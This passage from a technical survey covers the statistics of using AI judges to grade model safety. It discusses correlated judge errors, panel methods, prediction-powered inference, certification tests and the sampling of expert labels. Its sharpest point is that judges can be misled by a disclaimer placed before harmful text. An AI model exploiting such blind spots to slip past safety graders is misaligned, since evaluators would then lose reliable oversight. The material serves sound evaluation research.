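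Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because an evaluator needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The average member was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI questions, and the panel did 4.5 percentage points better. This fits with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, since using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

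More elaborate ways of counting votes did not help much either. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, a latent class model that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Its accuracy on MNLI was 70.7%, lower than that of a simple majority. Shared errors can make judges look accurate under a method like this, just as repeated errors can under the binomial model. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that chooses weights to offset the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

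Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the crowd, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that divide people. All nine judges missed the crowd's answer on 51 MNLI questions, and on 22 of these, no answer was chosen by even half the human labellers. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The correlation was also higher on RewardBench (0.44), which doesn't use crowd votes as its answer key.

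Kohli's figures don't transfer directly to safety grading, but the standing example can illustrate the effect of a similar correlation. Suppose half of each judge's errors are on responses that all nine judges get wrong, and the other half are independent. The correlation between two judges' errors is then a little under 0.5. A majority vote removes nearly all the independent errors, but the panel still misses 10 harmful responses and wrongly flags 245 harmless ones because every judge gets them wrong. It therefore flags 435 responses and reports a rate of 4.35%. That is much better than a single judge's 6.7% but still more than twice the true rate, and adding more judges with the same shared errors wouldn't lower it.

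### Modelling what the judges share

If judges share an error because they all react to the same feature, an evaluator might be able to detect that feature in their scores and remove its effect. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to do this without any human labels. They assume that each judge's score reflects the true quality of the response, one or more shared influences (such as a preference for long answers) and noise. With one shared influence, judge j's score is

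score j = a(j) × quality + b(j) × shared influence + noise.

If quality and the influence are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between the scores of judges j and k is a(j)a(k) + b(j)b(k), ignoring any direct link between the two judges. *CARE* separates the patterns that these two terms produce across the judges from direct links between particular judges, selects one to represent quality, and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it. For yes-or-no verdicts, another version uses how the verdicts of groups of three judges vary together. Across 12 public benchmarks, *CARE* reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

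The calculation doesn't identify which pattern is quality, though. Zhao and colleagues normally assume it is the strongest one, because quality should affect all judges while other influences are weaker or affect only some of them. This seems reasonable for ordinary chatbot answers but is riskier for responses to attacks, where all the judges may react more strongly to a disclaimer than to the harmful text after it. The method would then treat the disclaimer as the sign of quality and give more weight to the judges most misled by it. Where the assumption is doubtful, they suggest a small set of human-rated items as one way to identify the right pattern.

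Kohli argues that methods like *CARE* can't exceed the limit of two effective votes, but did not test *CARE*. The argument relies partly on the small difference between same-company and cross-company correlations. *CARE* looks for influences on any group of judges, whether or not they come from the same company, so that difference doesn't show whether it would work.

*RoPoLL* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which some members of the panel fail badly. It proves that such failures can shift a plain average by any amount, at least on a scale with no upper or lower limit. It also proposes a more robust way of combining scores and tests it with 13 open-weight judges. Methods of this type protect a panel from a minority of faulty judges, but not from a mistake that most of the panel makes.

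### Taking turns

Running every judge on every item multiplies the cost by the number of judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that judges take turns instead. The evaluator shuffles the items, gives the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, and returns to judge 1 after the last judge. Each item gets one verdict, as it would with a single judge.

To see why this works, let μ be the average score that the whole panel would give a tested model. Judge j's own average differs from this by an offset, g(j), which is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one. Because μ is the average over the panel, the K offsets must add up to zero. If one judge grades everything, the expected result is μ + g(j). If each judge grades an equal share of the shuffled items, the expected result is

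μ + [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(K)] / K = μ.

Choosing a judge at random for each item also gives μ on average, but some judges will get more items than others by chance, so the offsets don't cancel exactly. Without the shuffle, one judge might get all the questions on one subject.

Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of spending the same number of verdicts when the evaluator can collect several responses to each prompt. There are n prompts and B verdicts per prompt. V(response) is the variance between responses to the same prompt, V(offset) is the variance of the judges' offsets, and V(residual) covers the remaining noise. Leaving out the variance between prompts, which is the same in each case, the variances of the final score are:

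- all judges grade each response: [K × V(response) + V(residual)] / (nB)
- a random judge grades each response: [V(response) + V(offset) + V(residual)] / (nB)
- judges take turns: [V(response) + V(residual)] / (nB)

Using every judge on each response removes the offsets, but the evaluator can then grade only B/K responses per prompt, which is why K appears in the first formula. Having the judges take turns also removes the offsets, and each verdict is still on a new response.

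The researchers tested this with five models that each answered the questions and judged the answers: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges' offsets were large. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, Claude gave Qwen's answers an average of 5.99, while Llama gave the same answers 8.39. With five verdicts per question, having the judges take turns reduced the variance by about 27% to 40% compared with assigning them at random. It also reproduced the panel's ranking of the five models most often.

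| Who grades | Rank correlation with the full panel | Top model differs from the full panel's |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.716 | 51.3% |
| A random judge each time | 0.955 | 32.8% |
| All five judges | 0.969 | 27.2% |
| Judges in turn | 0.980 | 20.0% |

With 50 verdicts per question, the top model differed from the panel's top model only 0.2% of the time when judges took turns, but still about half the time with a single judge. This is another example of the single-judge ceiling described in the previous section. On MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations, all three ways of using several judges found the panel's top model every time, so there was little room for taking turns to improve the result.

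Having judges take turns corrects only the overall average. Each response still gets a single verdict, so the method is no better than an ordinary judge for finding the harmful responses, whereas a majority vote can correct some individual errors. Taking turns also gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. In one comparison on MT-Bench, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B rated its own answers joint best, although the panel as a whole ranked them last. The judges' offsets also change with the task, so an evaluator can't measure them once and subtract them from later results. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

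### Closer to the panel or closer to the truth

The ranking results measure how well each method reproduces the panel's own average. Like Messing's average over judges and prompts, this average includes any error that all the judges share. If every judge is too lenient by the same amount, the offsets still add up to zero and the leniency remains. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave correcting the panel against human or expert ratings to other work.

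Suppose the true harmful rate among the 10,000 responses in the standing example is 2%, but five judges would report 5.1%, 5.9%, 6.7%, 7.5% and 8.3%, an average of 6.7%. An evaluator who chose one judge at random would typically be about 1.1 points away from that average (the standard deviation of the five rates). Having each judge grade a random 2,000 responses would give a result very close to 6.7% and require 10,000 verdicts instead of the 50,000 needed for every judge to grade every response. Either way, using all five judges removes nearly all of the 1.1-point deviation from the panel average, but it reduces the root-mean-square error against the true rate only from about 4.8 points to 4.7.

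Much of the apparent disagreement about panels arises because studies compare them with different things. *Replacing Judges with Juries* showed that a panel can be a better choice than a single judge when nobody knows which judge to trust. Kohli compared a panel with correct answers and with its best member, and found that it helped far less than a panel of independent judges would. Zhu and colleagues compared cheaper methods with the full panel and found that having the judges take turns reproduces its results well. An evaluator with no expert labels therefore has good reason to rotate judges, which avoids depending on one judge's peculiarities at no extra cost. If some labels are available, using them to find the most accurate judge may work better.

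We can't tell from the five judges' verdicts alone how much using a panel helped. If the true rate were 6.7%, the same five reports would scatter evenly around it, and averaging them would remove all of the error instead of almost none. To tell these cases apart, someone has to determine which flagged responses are harmful and how many harmful ones the judges missed.

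## How can a small expert-graded sample correct many verdicts?

When experts label some of the responses that a judge has graded, the evaluator can use this calibration sample to measure the judge's error and correct the reported rate for all the responses. One correction estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. The other, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between expert labels and verdicts to the average verdict. In the running example, both give 2% on average, but they have different margins of error and fail under different conditions.

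### Inverting the error rates

A judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f flags a share q = f + (s − f)p of the responses, where p is the prevalence. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. The standing judge flags 6.7% of responses. Subtracting its false positive rate of 5% leaves 1.7 points, and dividing by 0.85 gives a corrected rate of 2%.

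The evaluator doesn't know s and f, so has to estimate them from the calibration sample. The estimate of s is the share of items that experts labelled harmful that the judge also flagged, and the estimate of f is the share of items they labelled harmless that it flagged. With 200 harmless items, the judge will flag 10 on average, but it could easily flag 6 or 14 by chance. If it flags 6, the estimated false positive rate is 3% and the corrected harmful rate is 4.3%. If it flags 14, the estimated false positive rate is 7%, which is higher than the overall flagged rate. The corrected rate is then negative, and the evaluator would have to report zero.

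The variance of the corrected rate has a term for each quantity that the evaluator estimates. With n verdicts, m₀ harmless calibration items and m₁ harmful ones, it is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

The table gives the contribution of each term in the running example, assuming 200 harmless and 20 harmful calibration items.

| What the evaluator estimates | Items used | Standard error it causes |
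|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 10,000 verdicts | 0.3 points |
| False positive rate | 200 harmless items | 1.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 20 harmful items | 0.2 points |
| All three together | | 1.8 points |

The corrected 95% interval runs from zero to about 5.5%, which is much wider than the uncorrected interval of 6.2% to 7.2% but contains the true rate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because 98% of the responses are harmless. Collecting more verdicts would barely narrow the interval. Experts would have to label about 2,500 harmless items to reduce the false positive rate's contribution to half a percentage point.

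The formula also assumes that the calibration items are independent. Suppose the 200 harmless items came from 20 templates of ten items each, and the judge's errors within a template were correlated at 0.3, as in the earlier example. The design effect would be 3.7, and the standard error from the false positive rate would rise from 1.8 to 3.4 points. Labelling one item from each of 200 templates would avoid this increase.

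### How well the inversion works in tests

A small calibration sample can also make the judge look perfect. If the judge catches all 20 harmful items, its estimated sensitivity is 100% and the sensitivity term in the variance is zero, although the true sensitivity could easily be 90%. To account for this, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of calibration items before calculating the interval's width.

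The interval was tested in simulations of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulation had 1,000 verdicts and 200 calibration items, half of which were correct answers, and there were 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every level. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

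The second test used human votes from Chatbot Arena to define the true win rates of six older models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration sample, and the researchers repeated the split 100 times. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, was between 95% and 99%. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could distinguish only models whose win rates were far apart.

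The same approach works for rubrics with more than two grades. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade, then inverts the full table of rates instead of using only two. In a simulation with six grades, a judge that avoided extreme grades put about 312 of 1,000 items in a middle grade that truly contained 250. The correction lowered this count to about 265. Each extra grade adds more rates to estimate, and a grade that experts rarely give will have few calibration items.

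### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate error rates. Experts label a random sample of the responses being evaluated, and the estimate is

average verdict + average of (expert label − verdict) in the sample,

where harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0. In a random sample of 200 responses from the running example, experts will label about 4 as harmful (2%) and the judge will flag about 13.4 (6.7%). The average difference is −4.7 points, and adding it to the judge's overall rate of 6.7% gives 2%. This estimate is right on average for any judge, however bad, provided that the sample is random and the labels are correct.

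The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can still be imprecise. With 200 expert labels, its standard error in the running example is 1.6 points. If the evaluator ignored the judge and reported the share of the 200 that experts labelled harmful, the standard error would be only 1.0 points, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts makes the estimate less precise.

This happens because the number of false alarms in the sample varies more than the number of harmful responses. The sample contains about 10 false alarms, give or take 3, and about 4 harmful responses, give or take 2. Each extra or missing false alarm moves the estimate by half a point. As a rough rule for rare harms, plain prediction-powered inference makes the estimate less precise when the judge makes mistakes more often than harm occurs. The standing judge is wrong on 5.1% of responses, and only 2% are harmful. When 30%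 of responses are harmful, the same judge reduces the standard error with 200 labels from 3.2 points to 1.9.

### Weighting the verdicts by their usefulness

A later version, PPI++, avoids this damage by giving the verdicts a weight, λ:

expert rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate outside the sample − flagged rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference and a weight of 0 gives the experts' result alone. With n unlabelled and m labelled responses, the weight that minimises the variance is

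λ = n/(n + m) × covariance(label, verdict) / variance(verdict).

For yes-or-no verdicts, the covariance divided by the variance equals the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. In the running example, these shares are 26.9% and 0.2%, a difference of 0.267. With 200 of the 10,000 responses labelled, n/(n + m) is 0.98, so the best weight is 0.98 × 0.267, or about 0.26.

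Suppose the sample of 200 contains 5 harmful responses (2.5%) and 16 flagged ones (8%), while the judge flags 6.7% of the rest, a difference of 1.3 points. The sample has too many flags, so it probably also has slightly too many harmful responses. The plain method subtracts the full 1.3 points, as if every extra flag were an extra harmful response, and gives an estimate of 1.2%. The weighted method subtracts only a quarter of that, because only about a quarter of flags are correct, and gives 2.2%.

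The table compares the methods when experts label 200 random responses. Such a sample has about 196 harmless responses and only 4 harmful ones, so the inversion is slightly less precise than before.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.0 points |
| Error-rate inversion | 1.9 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.9 points |

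Even the best use of the judge's 10,000 verdicts lowers the standard error of the experts' estimate only from 1.0 to 0.9 points, about as much as 57 more expert labels would. The gain is small largely because harmful responses are rare, so most of the judge's flags are false alarms. The evaluator also has to estimate the weight from the same few expert labels, and all these standard errors are approximate because the sample contains only around four harmful responses.

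### How close PPI++ comes to the best possible

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the corrections using the efficient influence function. This function describes how much each observation should move the best estimate, and statisticians use it to work out the smallest variance that any estimator of this kind can reach in large samples.

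The resulting estimator converts each verdict into the probability that an expert would call the response harmful. In the running example, a flag counts as 0.269 of a harmful response and a pass as 0.002. The evaluator averages these values over all the responses, then adds the average difference between the expert labels and these values in the sample. When verdicts and labels are both yes-or-no, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent to this estimator in large samples. Chen and colleagues also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, plain prediction-powered inference has a larger variance than this estimator, and error-rate inversion has a larger variance still.

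When the judge gives numerical scores, a single weight may not be enough. If a rise from 1 to 2 on the judge's scale means little but a rise from 2 to 3 means a lot, the evaluator does better to estimate the average expert score separately for each judge score. In simulations with uneven steps like these, all the corrections had about the right coverage, but the flexible ones gave narrower confidence intervals.

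The researchers also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes. The researchers used a random tenth of these as labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. The judges were weak, with sensitivity minus false positive rate between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.85 for the standing judge.

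| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
| Error-rate inversion | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | about 90% | 27 to 30 points |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so an interval 76 points wide rules out very little. Lee and colleagues got much narrower intervals from the same formula on other Chatbot Arena data. When the judge is weak, s − f is small, so dividing by it magnifies every error, and 41 to 49 labels are too few to estimate two error rates well.

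None of these tests closely resembles a safety evaluation. Win rates are near 50%, and the lowest prevalence in the simulations by Chen and colleagues was 10%. At 2% prevalence, with a few hundred labels, the theory still favours PPI++, but the quoted coverage figures don't show that its intervals would be reliable.

### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

Sometimes the evaluator knows a judge's error rates only roughly. Suppose the standing judge's false positive rate is between 4% and 6% and its sensitivity is between 80% and 95%. Putting the extremes into the inversion formula gives a harmful rate between 0.8% and 3.6%. More verdicts from the judge would not narrow this range, because it comes entirely from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the false positive rate could be as high as 6.7%, the range would extend down to zero.

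*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with expert labels. The method looks for the harmful rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, considering only error rates within the bounds. This stops a few unusual labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments the researchers calculated them from the expert labels, as the ranges that contained each error rate with 75% probability.

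On toxic comments and on a public collection of safety-related answers, the bounds reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and making separate estimates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

If the bounds exclude the judge's true error rates, however, they introduce a bias that never disappears. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false positive rate matters far more than one about sensitivity. In the inversion formula, assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%, while assuming a false positive rate of 4% instead of 5% would raise it to 3.1%. Using the same labels to calculate the bounds and then to run the method worked well in the experiments, but the researchers'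 theory doesn't cover it.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

A developer or regulator may want to know only whether a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the judge flags too few responses for that assumption to be plausible.

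The first step is to translate the tolerance t into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the tolerance would get, which is c = f + (s − f)t. The evaluator then subtracts a safety margin. To limit the risk of certifying an unacceptable model to 5%, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, and the model passes if its flagged rate is below

c − 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/n + t² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀].

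The last two terms under the root account for the uncertainty in the error rates, so a small calibration sample makes the test harder to pass.

Suppose the tolerance in the running example is 5% and the calibration set has 200 harmless and 20 harmful items. A model exactly at the tolerance would have a flagged rate of 9.25%. With a margin of 2.5 points, a model needs a flagged rate below about 6.7% to pass. The tested model's expected flagged rate is also 6.7%, so it would pass only about half the time, even though its true harmful rate is less than half the tolerance.

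Experts working alone would do better. If they labelled 200 random responses and the rule were to certify the model when no more than 4 were harmful, a model at the tolerance would pass less than 3% of the time and the tested model 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. With large samples, the judge-based test is more likely than the experts alone to certify a safe model if

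(s − f)² > [t² s(1 − s)/p + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

For the standing judge, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 2.8. With the same sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to be below about 0.5% to meet the condition.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and safety-related answers, the tests kept the rate of wrongful certification at about 5%. The judge-based test outperformed using expert labels alone when the judge was good. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better still, particularly with poor judges. Feng and colleagues' main argument for their own test is that it gives evaluators explicit error rates, which help them choose a judge. A hypothetical test given the true error rates outperformed all the practical ones, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap". The gap arises because the practical tests must estimate the error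 rates from a limited calibration sample.

The test's guarantee is weaker for rare failures than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the test controls wrongful certification in finite samples, but the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of each sample size. One of those sizes is the number of expert-labelled failures, and a random sample of 200 may contain four. The researchers acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest using exact binomial intervals instead. They also warn against choosing the judge with the calibration sample, because the judge that looks best on those items was probably a little lucky.

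### Calibration items from another model, attack or period

All the calculations so far assume that the calibration items resemble the responses being evaluated. Because expert labels are expensive, evaluators may want to reuse old ones, which can break this assumption. The resulting problem depends on what has changed since those labels were collected.

Suppose an evaluator has expert labels for a set of jailbreak attempts, 30% of them harmful, and wants to correct verdicts on ordinary requests, 2% of which are harmful. The judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both sets. Error-rate inversion still gives 2%, because it uses only those two rates from the labeled sample. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate, because the average difference between labels and verdicts depends on the proportion of harmful items. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations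 that kept the true accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration sample's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only error-rate inversion remained unbiased among the methods they compared.

Now suppose the judge's false positive rate is 5% on system A and 8% on system C, because the two systems from the earlier comparison write in different styles. The evaluator uses labels for A to correct the verdicts on C, whose true harmful rate is 1%. The table gives the expected result for both situations.

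| Method | Labels from jailbreaks, used on ordinary requests | Labels from system A, used on system C |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 1% |
| Raw verdicts | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Error-rate inversion | 2% | 4.5% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PPI++ | about 10% | 2.6% |

In the first case, the inversion is exactly right and PPI++ is the worst method, worse even than the raw verdicts. In the second case, no method does well, but PPI++ does best and the inversion is the worst of the corrections. Every correction in the second case also makes C look more harmful than A, although C's true rate is half of A's 2%.

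Reusing labels in the opposite direction is more dangerous. C's false positive rate of 8% is higher than A's flagged rate of 6.7%, so the inversion gives a negative harmful rate for A. An evaluator would then report that A produced no harmful responses, when its actual harmful rate is 2%.

Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other tested models. Even moderate differences in those rates between models distorted the results, and the distortion was worse for comparisons between models than for estimates of a single model. Reusing expert labels when the judge changes is safer, because the labels still apply to the same responses. The evaluator only has to run the new judge on those responses.

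Using the same prompts for both models doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model can answer them in a different style, and that the judge can react differently to that style. For each new model, the paper proposes having experts label some of the responses and testing whether the difference between their labels and the calibrated scores averages zero. If it doesn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or make no claim about that model's absolute rate.

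Even 200 labels can be too few for this check. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the verdicts on system A and applies them to system B, which is equally harmful but has the 8% false positive rate. The average difference would be about 0.8 points, but with 200 labels from B, its standard error is 0.9 points. The check would usually miss this difference, so a pass is weak evidence when harm is rare.

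A new attack can change both the prevalence and the error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, so labels from plain requests may not calibrate verdicts on jailbreaks, and labels from one jailbreak may not calibrate verdicts on another. Both can also change over time. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names. One study he cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the judge is also a commercial model, its error rates may change without notice. Evaluators could detect some of these changes by storing the judge's verdicts on the labelled items and occasionally running it on them again.

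### Correcting each group of items separately

If a change in the mix of responses causes the problem, estimating the judge's error rates separately for each type of response can solve it. Suppose 20% of the tested model's responses discuss a dangerous topic at length, and the judge's false positive rate is 15% on these and 2.5% on the others. The overall false positive rate is 5%, as before. A new version of the model discusses such topics in 40% of its responses but is no more harmful than the old one, and 2% of its responses of each type are harmful. The overall false positive rate is now 7.5%, and the judge flags 9.15% of responses. Correcting the flagged rate with the old false positive rate of 5% gives an estimate of 4.9% harmful responses. Correcting each type's flagged rate separately and averaging the results according to the new mix gives the true rate of 2%.

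The extra robustness reduces precision. Of 200 randomly chosen harmless calibration items from the old version, only about 40 discuss a dangerous topic, and these now represent 40% of the responses. The standard error from the false positive rates therefore rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points.

This requires the evaluator to know which groups matter. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to find them automatically with a method called CaLLM, which adjusts the judge's stated confidence that one answer is better than another. The aim is multicalibration, which means that among items in any group with similar confidence, the average confidence matches the share of people who preferred that answer. CaLLM searches for groups using a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in content, so it can correct a group that nobody has named.

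The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of paired answers, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They measured the largest calibration error among groups defined by the order of the answers, their length and the model family that wrote them. CaLLM reduced this error by a median of about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for family, compared with about 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of the other methods. The judge's choices also matched people's preferences more often, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying which groups to correct reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

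These results don't yet extend to safety verdicts. All the tests used pairs of answers, and although one dataset has safety-related prompts, the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct rather than the safer one. The gains were largest on the datasets with tens of thousands of labelled pairs, far more than most evaluators could get from experts. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and a new attack may produce a type of response missing from the calibration data. Like prediction-powered inference, calibrated confidence depends on how common harm is within each group, so it can become invalid if that changes, even if the judge behaves as before.

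### When the expert labels are wrong

All these methods treat the expert labels as the truth. Random disagreements among experts add noise, but a consistent bias carries over into the corrected rate. If experts catch all the harmful responses but also label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, both corrections will give about 3% in the running example instead of 2%. More labels from the same experts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Feng and colleagues note that a certificate also inherits any bias in the labels behind it.

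Expert errors can do more damage when an evaluator reuses the judge's measured error rates on a different set of responses. If 2% of responses are truly harmful and experts mislabel 1% of the harmless ones, about a third of the responses they call harmful are in fact harmless. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts', it will flag few of these, and its measured sensitivity will be 62% instead of 90%. On the original responses, this only raises the estimated share of harmful responses from 2% to 3%. But if the evaluator applies the same error rates to a jailbreak set in which 30% of responses are harmful, the correction turns the judge's flagged rate of 30.5% into an estimate of 45%. Small expert errors can therefore make inversion unreliable even when only the prevalence changes, a case it is supposed to handle.

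Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. They suggest that where experts genuinely disagree about what counts as harmful, evaluators may have to estimate a distribution of human judgements instead of a single true rate. Having two experts independently label part of the calibration sample would show how often they disagree, but it would not reveal mistakes they share.

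## Which cases should the experts grade?

The corrections in the previous section assume a fixed set of expert labels, but an evaluator can usually choose which responses the experts read. In the running example, one way of choosing 200 responses halves the standard error, while another gives no information about the harmful responses the judge missed.

### Splitting the sample by verdict

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection. With 200 expert labels, the standard error of the estimated harmful rate is 1.0 percentage point. The selection doesn't depend on the judge, so the evaluator can reuse the labels to check a different judge. But the experts grade about 187 responses that the judge passed, nearly all of them harmless, and only about 13 that it flagged.

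In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the responses into groups (strata), samples each group separately and weights each result by the group's share of all responses. The standing judge's verdicts already divide the 10,000 responses into 670 flagged and 9,330 unflagged. If experts label 100 from each group, the estimated harmful rate is

0.067 × harmful share of the flagged sample + 0.933 × harmful share of the unflagged sample.

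These shares are 26.9% and 0.2% on average, which gives 2% overall. Each group adds (group's share of responses)² × h(1 − h) / (labels in the group) to the variance, where h is the group's harmful share. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and a random sample would need about 700 labels to match it.

| How the evaluator chooses 200 responses | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
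| At random | about 13 | about 187 | 1.0 points |
| By verdict, in proportion to group size | 13 | 187 | 0.9 points |
| By verdict, equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 0.5 points |
| By verdict, best split | 82 | 118 | 0.5 points |

The best split is Neyman allocation, which makes each group's number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. The evaluator doesn't know those standard deviations in advance, but here the equal split is almost as good.

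Proportional sampling gives the same standard error as applying PPI++ to a random sample. Both methods use the verdicts to adjust for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flagged responses, so using both gains little. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using four datasets in which people had already graded every item. They hid the human grades, revealed only those for the items each method sampled, and compared the estimates with the full results. On the three preference datasets, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher when they sampled without grouping items by the judge's scores than when they sampled proportionally from ten such groups. After sampling by group, even the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

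The evaluator has to keep the weights in every later calculation. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard corrections assume a response's chance of getting an expert label doesn't depend on its verdict or its true label. The sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses breaks this assumption. Without weights, the estimated false positive rate would be 42% instead of 5%, and the estimated sensitivity would be 99% instead of 90%. Putting the unweighted figures into the inversion formula would give a negative rate of harmful responses.

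### Checking only the flagged responses

If the experts use all 200 labels on flagged responses, where they will find most of the harm, the resulting estimate will leave out the harm that the judge missed. Multiplying the precision they measure by the flagged rate would again give 1.8%, with a standard error of only 0.2 points.

Experts who review only the flagged responses can't tell how many harmful responses the judge missed. Suppose the judge had missed 200 harmful responses instead of 20, and had flagged the same 670. The experts would read the same responses and report the same harmful rate of 1.8%, but the true rate would be 3.8% and the judge's sensitivity 47%. Reviewing only flagged responses therefore lets them estimate precision, but not sensitivity or the harmful rate.

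### When the experts find no missed harm

Labelling 100 unflagged responses is a limited safeguard. Only 20 of the 9,330 are harmful, so the sample will miss all of them about 80% of the time. The estimate is then 1.8% on average, and the usual formula includes no uncertainty about the unflagged group, because h(1 − h) is zero. A typical 95% interval would run from 1.2% to 2.4%. In the remaining fifth of samples, each harmful response found stands for about 93 in the whole group and adds 0.9 points, so the estimate jumps to about 2.7% or more. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually slightly too low and occasionally much too high.

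The interval of 1.2% to 2.4% still contains the true rate, but only because the judge missed very little. If its sensitivity were 50%, 100 of the 9,410 unflagged responses would be harmful. A sample of 100 unflagged responses would include none of them about a third of the time, and the interval would then typically run from 0.6% to 1.4%, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

An exact binomial limit reflects the uncertainty better. If none of 100 labeled responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3%. In the running example, the evaluator could then have missed up to about 275 harmful responses, which is more than the 200 harmful responses in the entire set. When no harmful responses are found, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels, so the evaluator would need about 600 such labels to lower it to 0.5%.

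### Dividing labels between harmful and harmless responses

An evaluator who uses error-rate inversion also has to decide how many calibration items should be harmful and how many harmless. Lee and colleagues give an algorithm for this. In the notation used here, it works as follows:

1. Experts provide a small pilot set, for example ten harmful and ten harmless responses.
2. The evaluator estimates the judge's false positive rate and miss rate from the pilot, adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each group. The ratio of the two rates is κ.
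3. With q as the flagged rate and m as the total number of labels, the number of harmful calibration items is m / [1 + (1/q − 1)√κ].
4. The rest are harmless, and neither group may be smaller than its pilot.

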